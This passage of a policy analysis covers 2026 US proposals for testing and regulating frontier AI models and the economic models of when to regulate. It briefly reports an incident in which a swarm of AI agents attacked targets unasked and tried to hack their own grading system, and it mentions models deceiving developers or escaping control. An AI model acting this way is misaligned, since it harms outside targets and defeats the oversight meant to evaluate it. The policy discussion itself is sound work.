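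Amodei also cited Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy, which ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. He wrote that when the company fixed a list of requirements for future models, the likely result was that minor requirements took up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list at all. Congress can't rewrite a statute as easily as a company can rewrite its own policy.

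In 2025 Anthropic supported only transparency laws. It expected published test results and incident reports to show when a risk had become definite, so that lawmakers could then write a rule to fit it. By June 2026 Amodei thought some risks had become definite. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a threat frontier models now posed to cybersecurity.

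That evidence met the condition only for hacking. Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind. These were forecasts, which Anthropic had treated in 2024 as too weak a basis for legislation. Someone who applied the timing argument strictly would have accepted tests for hacking in June and waited on tests for the other risks.

The Hugging Face incident provided evidence about loss of control. In September, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the internet. In June he had warned against adopting rules stricter than mandatory testing before the evidence supported them, but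 by September he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

Anthropic's history also shows the risk of waiting. Amodei worried in June that the government's first steps were at least a year behind the technology. Wiblin raised a similar objection to Ball, that a government that waits until the danger is visible will not have a regulator ready.

Critics suspect that Amodei had a commercial motive for proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This criticism has some force against a limit on the pace of development, since an industry-wide slowdown suits whoever is ahead. It has less force against required tests, which Anthropic would also have to pass and from which small rivals would be exempt. Anthropic could be right despite a commercial motive, but lawmakers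 have good reason not to let it write the details of the rules.

### One model under Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its detailed proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, alongside the June essay. Suppose a company earns $800 million a year from AI and has just trained a model using 5 × 10²⁵ computing operations.

The framework covers this company because it has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and earns more than $500 million a year from AI. If it earned nothing, the framework would still cover it if it spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. SB 1047 set its computing threshold ten times higher and would not have covered this model. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

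The company first tests the model itself for four risks:

- help with biological weapons
- offensive hacking
- loss of control
- automated research that could speed up any of the other three

The company publishes a safety framework that explains how it judges these risks and names the executive responsible. If the new model is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones, or has weaker safeguards, the company also publishes the test methods and results when it releases the model publicly. Every six months it publishes a risk report on all the models it offers, plus any substantially riskier ones that it uses only internally.

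Next, a third-party evaluator gets the unredacted risk report, access to the company's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It then publishes a review stating whether it disagrees with the company's main claims. The evaluator must not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic recognises that companies will look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund.

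The evaluator reviews the latest six-monthly report, and the framework does not tie that review to the release date. The invented company could therefore release its model in February and receive the evaluator's findings in May. As written, the plan is closer to a regular audit with penalties than to aircraft certification, which is the comparison Amodei's essay makes.

The government then decides whether to act. Anthropic offers several options here, and in the main one an agency may step in on any of four grounds:

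1. The company did not complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or stop the company releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

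A law could combine three safeguards against arbitrary use of the agency's power. The agency might have to sue, so that a court would impose the penalty. It might be allowed to act only on the four grounds, not on its own opinion of the risk. And it would have to treat models of equal ability alike, with a fast appeal for any company that thought it had not. Together these would answer much of Loesel's worry that officials will use an approval power to extract political favours. An official who disliked the invented company's politics would need an adverse finding from its evaluator, or a missed paperwork duty, before doing anything. But if the evaluator wrongly passes the model and the paperwork is in order, the agency has no ground to act, even if its own experts disagree.

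Finally, the company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The definition covers theft of the model, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. That definition looks too narrow after the summer of 2026. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception.

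### How the leaked bill differed

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The company said the draft put its June framework into legislative language. The draft mostly contained the framework's lighter options, and in places it was weaker than any of them.

The draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The requirement that the risk be imminent could keep the government from blocking some dangerous models, such as one that could help a patient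 amateur build a weapon over two years, because a judge may not find that risk imminent on the day of release.

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

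Evaluators would register with the department and certify their own qualifications. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The June framework had warned about this and suggested licences and random assignment to prevent it.

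The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and barred state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June Anthropic had written that Congress should override state law only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. Hashim did find some improvements over the main rival bill, in company security and in how it handled models that escape containment or automate AI research.

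*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a real legal standard, and that courts can act quickly in an emergency, as they already do in cases of dangerous workplaces. The casualty threshold came from California law. He conceded that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power, and promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

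Mowshowitz replied that a workplace hazard is an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. Which of them is right depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the mistake. Wrongly blocking a model costs its developer some weeks of revenue, which is probably a lot of money given Ball's point that models are profitable only for a short time. A dangerous model left online while lawyers argue could do much more damage, and if its developer has published it for download, a later order to take it down will achieve very little.

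In October, critics of Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill complained that the company wanted weak rules to protect itself, which complicates the charge that it wants strict rules to hurt its rivals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. By then, two of Anthropic's models had been forced off the market, so the company had reason to fear an unpredictable government.

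### The other proposals

OpenAI published its own blueprint eight days before Anthropic published its framework. The main difference is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute adds that most of what the plan needs, including threshold definitions and organisations to do the assessing, does not exist yet.

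Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy that would assess AI risks and inform federal oversight. Hawley called it "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, is more detailed, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It grew out of a June House draft that relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over releases, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes. The July version added an emergency power to block releases.

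| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | Who can block | On what standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier developers, with thresholds still to be defined | Outside assessors | Not the assessors | Mostly still to be defined |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developers above 10²⁵ operations with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards, or a failure to evaluate properly |
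| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest companies | The commerce secretary, for a limited time | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Still in dispute | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | A model judged unsafe |
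| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | Frontier developers | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers in the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and report serious incidents. A developer that has also taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that the developer follows it. If a developer exceeds $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed verifier must judge whether its framework is good enough.

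Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the two kinds of check to marking an essay. Anyone can quickly confirm that a student answered the question, but judging the argument takes much longer. The bill reserves the slower check for the few companies most likely to need it. However, it assigns companies to tiers based on money, which is only loosely related to danger. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still stay out of the top tier because it had nothing to sell yet.

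The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which will be hard to do. In an invented example, a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and might contribute to a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. Honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the odds of something that has never happened, and the developer chooses which licensed expert to hire. Bullock predicted that under the leaked bill, competition without licences would reward leniency. King thinks competition between licensed verifiers will reward good work because the government can revoke a poor verifier's licence, but this works only if officials are willing to do so.

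For emergencies, the act follows the sequence Mowshowitz wants. The commerce secretary could suspend a model after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is valuable to anyone worried about arbitrary power because it replaces improvised orders with one written procedure.

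The September draft came from the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have given developers a duty of care, a legal duty to design their products to try to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might have been able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Stan reports that the negotiators were fighting over who would run the tests. Semafor's sources considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

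Advocacy groups had meanwhile raised their demands. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for safety standards set by the government, independent evaluation of models before both internal and external use, and freedom for states to go further.

### What has changed since October

Since the leak, proposals have become stricter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the industry as a whole. Stanton reports that government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests, and that the government could block internal training as well as public releases. The government would have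 to follow a defined process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

Amodei also took the opposite approach to state law from the October bill. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to do more in most areas. He added that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. He would therefore keep existing law in place, but he differs from those who think it is enough.

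Three bills had been proposed by early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a House discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and that none would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden them. The revised version is still the least prescriptive of the three bills.

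Members of both parties formed a caucus on AI safety legislation in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that President Trump's administration would veto anything the Democrats passed, so they would need enough Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now be willing to cooperate.

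### Positions between waiting and testing

Some people accept that the government needs to know what frontier models can do but do not want to require tests. The mildest alternative is voluntary testing, which Loesel and Ball both favoured in June 2026. It needs no new law, and officials can change the tests as they learn more. Voluntary commitments have also spread. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some other companies adopted similar safeguards against biological weapons, and it credits policies like its own with helping to shape SB 53 and the European Union's rules. But it admits that its thresholds did not create the consensus about AI risk that the company had hoped for. Voluntary testing is a good way to develop tests and works well while every company wants to cooperate, but it does not guarantee that the tests will be run, because a company in a hurry can stop.

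Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. A developer may have dozens of versions of a model running at once, so an inspector who knows how the company makes decisions may learn more than one who tests a single version on a single day. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act partly works this way, because the verifier assesses the company's governance and precautions along with its models. Amodei's embedded evaluators would go further, with roughly the same access to the company as an employee. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

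Under company-based rules, a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and good procedures don't show whether a particular model can design a virus. An inspector who works with the same people for years may also start to adopt their views. Company-based rules and model tests seem to make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well, so there is little reason to choose only one.

LawAI calls its 2026 approach "radical optionality", which it describes as research and policy meant to preserve flexibility. The government would build the capacity to act quickly but impose restrictions only when it needs them. That could mean hiring technical staff, requiring incident reports and writing emergency powers in advance. LawAI has also published a report on how to bring technical experts into government during an AI-related national security crisis.

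This is probably the best of the middle positions, because it addresses both halves of the Collingridge dilemma. Officials don't have to guess which restrictions the technology will need, or build an agency in the middle of a crisis. It would also cost little if the dangers never came. The difficulty is deciding when to act. Amodei describes Anthropic's earlier strategy similarly, as preserving options and preparing to react fast, and he judged that the reaction came about a year late. Someone must have the authority and the nerve to act, so a bill of this kind needs a written trigger, such as a test result that automatically starts a review.

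### Thresholds, hidden models and slow agencies

Compute thresholds go out of date as training gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act as introduced made this worse by letting the new under secretary for AI security raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. King would let officials move it in either direction and would also cover any model that scored high enough on approved tests of dangerous ability.

If the threshold is based on ability, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. To get around this, the law could require a short, inexpensive screening test for every fairly large model, and the full evaluation only for those that score highly on it. But this would apply to more companies, and some small developers would have to run tests for the first time.

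Testing before release also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. This problem has become much more serious. ARI complains in its letter that companies have not been open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models, and Amodei says AI now drives much of the work of building its successors. A company could run its most dangerous model for months, with access to the company's computers and research, without ever releasing it.

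Proposals are starting to address internal use more fully. Anthropic's June framework dealt with internal models mainly by requiring a report on the riskiest ones. Emergency orders under FRONTIER could restrict internal use, and Amodei's November principles call for a risk assessment at the start of training and again before internal use. Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it lets a newly trained model that advances the frontier work on improving future models.

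Checks inside the laboratory are more intrusive and probably more expensive than a test before release. Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and pausing to examine each one would slow research even when nothing was wrong. The sensible compromise may be to check at a few fixed points, such as before the model can use the internet or help train a successor.

American agencies are also slow. To make a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments, respond to them and defend the result in court. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a company that dislikes a rule has a better chance of overturning it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced allowed 180 days for each of its three main sets of rules, including those for licensing verifiers. If the president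 signed such a bill on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due in late August. The government would then have to license the verifiers, who would need to hire people and carry out their first assessments. Those might arrive in early 2028 if nobody sued. By then, the companies would probably have released several more generations of models.

Congress could save time by writing the tests into the statute, but then companies would spend most of their effort on requirements that no longer matter, the problem Amodei described. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, which also avoided agency rules, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act would have the agency license the verifiers and let them choose and update the tests. That would be much faster once it was running, but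 private firms, paid by the companies they examine, would decide how much risk of a catastrophe the public should accept.

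## What economic models say about when to regulate

Delaying a decision can allow it to be made with better information. Economists call the value of being able to wait "option value", and it is greatest when the decision is irreversible. A company therefore gives up little option value by releasing a model early if it can still switch the model off, but much more if anyone can download it.

In an invented example, a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. It will bring $10 billion in benefits if it is safe and do $30 billion of damage if it isn't, so releasing it today has an expected value of $2 billion. A year of study would show whether it is safe but would reduce the benefits by a tenth. If the company waits and then releases the model only if it is safe, the expected value is $7.2 billion, so waiting is better. But if the company could withdraw an unsafe model after the first $3 billion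 of damage, releasing it today would be worth $7.4 billion, and waiting would be slightly worse.

Similarly, a legislature that passes a rule it never manages to repeal loses the chance to write a better one later. The argument for waiting before legislating is therefore the same as the argument for testing before release. Both irreversible steps deserve caution, so the comparison depends on which mistake is easier to fix. Congress can let a testing rule with an expiry date lapse, but a published model stays available. However, letting the rule lapse this year doesn't help a patient who needed a treatment last year that the rule delayed.

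### If society learns by waiting

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the formal case for going slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), they modelled an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster that damages every sector using it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. They give the example of schools, which may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

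They also assume that a more capable technology does more damage, and that society learns about the danger by waiting. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, regardless of how many sectors have switched. If μ is that chance and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, then μ falls each year by about λ × μ × (1 − μ).

The working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), illustrates this with a 20% initial chance of disaster and an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

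A sector should switch to the new technology once its yearly gain exceeds μ × λ × η times the lasting loss it would suffer, where η is the chance of being unable to switch back. If η is one half, μ × λ × η starts at 0.5%, so a sector that might get stuck with a $100 billion loss should at first switch only if it gains more than $500 million a year. Sectors with little to lose go first, and the others follow as the danger looks less likely. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. In the example, it reaches every sector in about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year.

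If the technology raises growth to 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Full adoption comes later because faster growth raises the present value of a permanent loss. At the model's discount rate of 4% a year, a loss that starts at $1 a year is worth about $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits become more valuable too, but a short delay loses only a small part of them, whereas a sector that gets stuck suffers the whole loss. The result requires damages that are large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Even then, faster growth can speed up adoption in the early years, when the new technology is only starting to pull ahead of the old one.

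The 40- and 60-year figures are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they chose the range of damages themselves. The 60-year case also puts growth within 0.2 percentage points of the discount rate, where small changes in either greatly change the result. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values.

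Firms bear only part of the damage from a new technology, so they adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks less likely. A uniform tax may not work, because the firms that would do the most harm to others may lose the least themselves and so adopt first. This advice supports rules on particular uses, such as AI in schools. It supports testing frontier models only indirectly, by showing that caution has value when adoption can't be reversed.

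### If society learns by using

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumed instead that harm shows up only when people use the technology, and is more likely to show up when more people use it. Delaying adoption then postpones both the benefits and the discovery of harms.

Suppose an AI system brings $1 billion in benefits in each of two periods. There is a 26% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does $4 billion of damage in each period. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The expected result in the first period is a loss of $0.04 billion, so a regulator who could not learn whether the system was harmful would refuse to approve it. But if everyone uses the system in the first period, any harm becomes visible, and the regulator can then keep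 a safe system and drop a harmful one. This makes the second period worth about $0.67 billion in expectation, which more than makes up for the expected loss in the first.

The answer changes if people can't stop using the system. Full adoption then has an expected loss of about $0.08 billion, because a harmful system goes on doing damage. In this simple model, releasing the system to half the users first is better than either full adoption or refusal, with an expected gain of about $0.12 billion. The limited release has an even chance of revealing any harm, and only half as many people are left using a harmful system. If no harm appears, the rest can join in the second period.

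Gans compares how the chance to learn should affect early adoption in each situation:

| | People can stop using the technology | People cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Harm appears only in use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if adoption looked worthwhile anyway; perhaps faster if it did not |
| Tests can find harm without use | No change | Adopt more slowly if adoption looked worthwhile anyway; otherwise no change |

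Which of the two models applies depends on whether testers can discover the harm without putting the technology into general use. If they can, waiting for them to finish makes sense, at least when release is hard to reverse. Otherwise, a pause mostly wastes time.

Gans expects laboratory tests to work when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with drugs and building materials, and to work poorly when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions of people use it. A trial can also make a useful product look harmful. For example, students might lose motivation at first when AI makes their assignments easy, though it gives them new ways to learn in the longer term.

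Testers can find out whether a model can break into computer networks or give real help with a virus without offering it to the public. The assumption that people can learn before release is therefore fairly reasonable for the short list of catastrophic abilities in the narrow proposals. Gans's assumption seems closer to the truth for hiring software or AI in schools. This fits the rest of the case against broad rules, because an early rule is most likely to delay the evidence it should be based on when it covers uses like these.

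Learning by using also works only if society survives the harm well enough to act on what it learned. Gans wrote mainly about harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which a government can see and respond to. A pandemic caused with a model's help would show that the model was dangerous, but withdrawing the model by then would do little good.

Acemoglu and Lensman make learning too easy in a different way, because their model assumes that knowledge grows simply as time passes. In practice, somebody has to run the tests. A six-month pause in which nobody examines the AI model has all the drawbacks of delay but produces almost no knowledge.

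### A limit that moves with the evidence

Society probably learns in both ways at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, modeled both kinds of learning together, with a company that may know more than the regulator and cares too little about harm to others. They proved that the best policy, judged by its worst case, is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, and sets each new cap using what it has learned so far.

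A regulator might, for example, let a company offer a model to a thousand users, then to a hundred thousand, and then to everyone, with the size and timing of each step depending on what had happened so far. The regulator would cap each step at the point where it would have stopped if it had been running the company. The cap holds back a company that wants to go further. A company that stops earlier probably knows something worrying, and its caution helps everyone else, so the regulator does not need to find out what the company knows.

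The regulator does need to measure how far the company has gone and decide where it would have stopped in the company's place. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them, which is most of what the two sides disagree about. Their proof supports having a cap but doesn't establish how strict it should be, so even a very loose cap would be consistent with it.

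In 2023 many prominent people signed a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that was premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This evidence supports those who wanted to wait before regulating, but it is weaker support for waiting longer, because the lessons came from models less capable than the next ones.

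Slowing down can give people time to reduce a danger as well as understand it. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite safety research, vaccines and new legal rules as examples, and show that their result still holds when a dangerous technology can become safe over time. Supporters of testing therefore have a reason for delay even when nobody doubts that a danger is real.

### Liability, limited trials and waiting periods

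The best formal support for rules that act after harm comes from another model by Gans. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) compares policies when two versions of a technology might each turn out to be harmful and people learn which by using them. Liability often did better than a restriction in advance, because a ban stops research that might have made a technology worth having despite its harm. Under liability, a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to allow for the risk before anyone knows whether the damage is real.

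This works only if the developer's estimate of the expected damage is close to society's. Suppose a model might do $10 billion of damage, and its developer would have to pay for all of it. Society puts the chance at 10%, so it expects $1 billion of damage. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so it expects to pay $100 million. It stands to earn $500 million, so it will release the model in good faith.

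João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles changed their conclusions between versions of their paper on this problem. In the 2023 version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, they found that neither required testing nor regulatory approval was enough alone. Required testing combined with liability came close to the best result when testing was cheap, even if the developer could not pay for all the damage it caused.

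The later version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), gives more weight to disagreement. Making developers pay for the damage gives them the right incentives if they share society's beliefs about the risk, but not if they are more optimistic. A tax before release could correct for the difference, but the regulator would have to know what each developer really believed. Optimists would owe more tax, so every developer would have a reason to claim to be worried.

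In the first stage of their solution, the regulator decides whether to allow general release or require a trial with a limited number of users. If it requires a trial, it then uses the results to decide whether to approve wider release or withdraw the model. This is close to staged safety testing, and it doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of a company running such a trial voluntarily.

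A trial needs enough users to reveal anything. In the model, the chance of learning rises with the number of users, but each additional user adds less. If certainty takes a million users and the chance is proportional to the square root of their number, 10,000 users give only a 10% chance of learning anything. Expert testers may need far fewer attempts to find a rare danger, such as help with a biological weapon. Guerreiro and colleagues mention expert testing but leave it out of the model for simplicity.

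The two-stage policy also depends on being able to withdraw the model. If release is irreversible, a limited trial loses its purpose, so the policy suits a model on its developer's servers much better than one that people can download. The policy gives officials the power to block a model, but the paper assumes a regulator who wants only what is best for society, so it doesn't address Loesel's fear that officials will use such a power for political ends.

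A test and a waiting period can look alike in a statute but have opposite effects. In a preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) modelled two companies that improve their AI systems over time, where the first to release wins a larger market share. In the model, both companies release too early. A minimum quality standard fixes this because neither gains by rushing out a system that cannot pass.

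A fixed waiting period lowers model quality if the company has to freeze the model while it waits. Each company submits its model earlier to keep its place in the queue, so the release date stays the same and the model is less finished. In Qi's numerical example, competing companies release models at a quality of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A wait half as long as their development time lowers quality to about 0.17, while the best standard raises it to about 0.93.

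The effect disappears if companies can keep improving the model during the wait. That is a problem for testing, because testers need the released model to be the one they examined. A law can reduce the problem by letting a company release a model as soon as it passes, and by allowing a quick retest after a fix. The 30-day review that critics of delay worry about is least harmful when 30 days is the most time testers can take, rather than a minimum wait for every company.

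Qi assumes that higher quality means less harm. That is reasonable when an AI model gives bad advice because its developer rushed it, but wrong for hacking, where a more capable model may well be more dangerous. A pass mark for frontier models would have to be based on safety, measured separately from general ability, and Qi's economic model doesn't include a way to do this.

### Racing companies

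To study how much competition speeds up AI development, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled three companies that start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026). In the model, a race between them takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A common rule limiting how much computing power each company could use to make AI more capable would lengthen development to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

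The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into this research, and set the strength of competition so that they would choose to do this. The 69 months, the 6% and an explanation for the gap come from the model.

Part of the explanation is that each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Moving faster also improves its chance of becoming the commercial leader. Gan measures risk as accumulated hazard, the total over the months. Under the common rule, the companies would accept another month of delay if it lowered the total by 0.0025. A racing company would want a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the lead.

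Audits alone do not slow the race in this model. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which requires audits but sets no limit on speed, so a company gains as much from going faster as it did before. If audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The drop would be larger if companies did not respond by racing harder. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4%.

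Required tests wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way. An auditor who only reports doesn't change the reward for coming first, but a test that a company must pass before release removes much of the reward for being first with an unsafe model. Qi's quality standard works this way. Such a test would do less about a race to build models for internal use, because the company never has to seek approval to release them.

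Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves little. If one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would slow only partly, and the risk would fall to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve by binding all three. This result formalizes the complaint that a careful company gives up its lead for a small public benefit.

There are good reasons not to lean on the particular numbers:

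- If the racing companies face a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The direction is the same, but the gain is 21 percentage points instead of 69.
- Below a probability of about 12%, competition of any strength fails to produce the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%, though Gan argues that the right figure for such a fast takeoff should be higher than general estimates.
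- Delay helps only because safety researchers learn useful things in the meantime. If they learned nothing, slower development would add danger, since people would spend longer with risky systems.
- The common rule maximises the companies' own expected payoff. It leaves out what customers lose when better AI arrives later, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best speed for society.

The rule that produces the 69-month figure would also cut this research to 0.06% of computing power, nearly halting it. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, development would take 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

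In theory, a government could reduce the danger without slowing development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a companion model of a single company in which computing power is moved from customers to safety research, mostly early on. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability, but customers get less service in the meantime.

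Publishing test results might also make restraint easier to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two companies that would each like to go slowly if the other did. A company that can develop a stronger model in secret may build a lasting lead before its rival notices. When the abilities of unreleased models are public, the rival can respond quickly, so cheating is less tempting. This is an argument for requiring companies to disclose test results for unreleased models, even if regulators have no power to block anything. Disclosure would help less if a company not covered by the rule could use the published results to catch up.

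### When a test is worth its cost

A much simpler calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Requiring a test for a model pays when

p × s × H > D + (1 − p) × f × L

p is the chance that the model is dangerous, s is the share of dangers that the test catches and prevents, and H is the harm a dangerous model would do. On the other side, D is the loss from delay, f is the share of safe models that the test wrongly holds back, and L is the loss from each false alarm.

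In an illustrative case, a dangerous model would cause $500 billion of harm, delaying a model to test it costs $1 billion, and wrongly holding back a safe model costs $5 billion. The test stops 60% of dangerous models and holds back 10% of safe ones. If 1% of models are dangerous, the test prevents $3 billion of expected harm per model and costs about $1.5 billion, so it is worth having. It breaks even when about 0.5% of models are dangerous.

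| Change to the example | Chance of danger at which the test breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| The test stops 20% of dangers, not 60% | 1.5% |
| The test holds back half of all safe models | 1.2% |
| Delay costs $10 billion | 3.5% |
| The harm is $50 billion | 4.9% |
| The harm is $1 billion | The test never pays |

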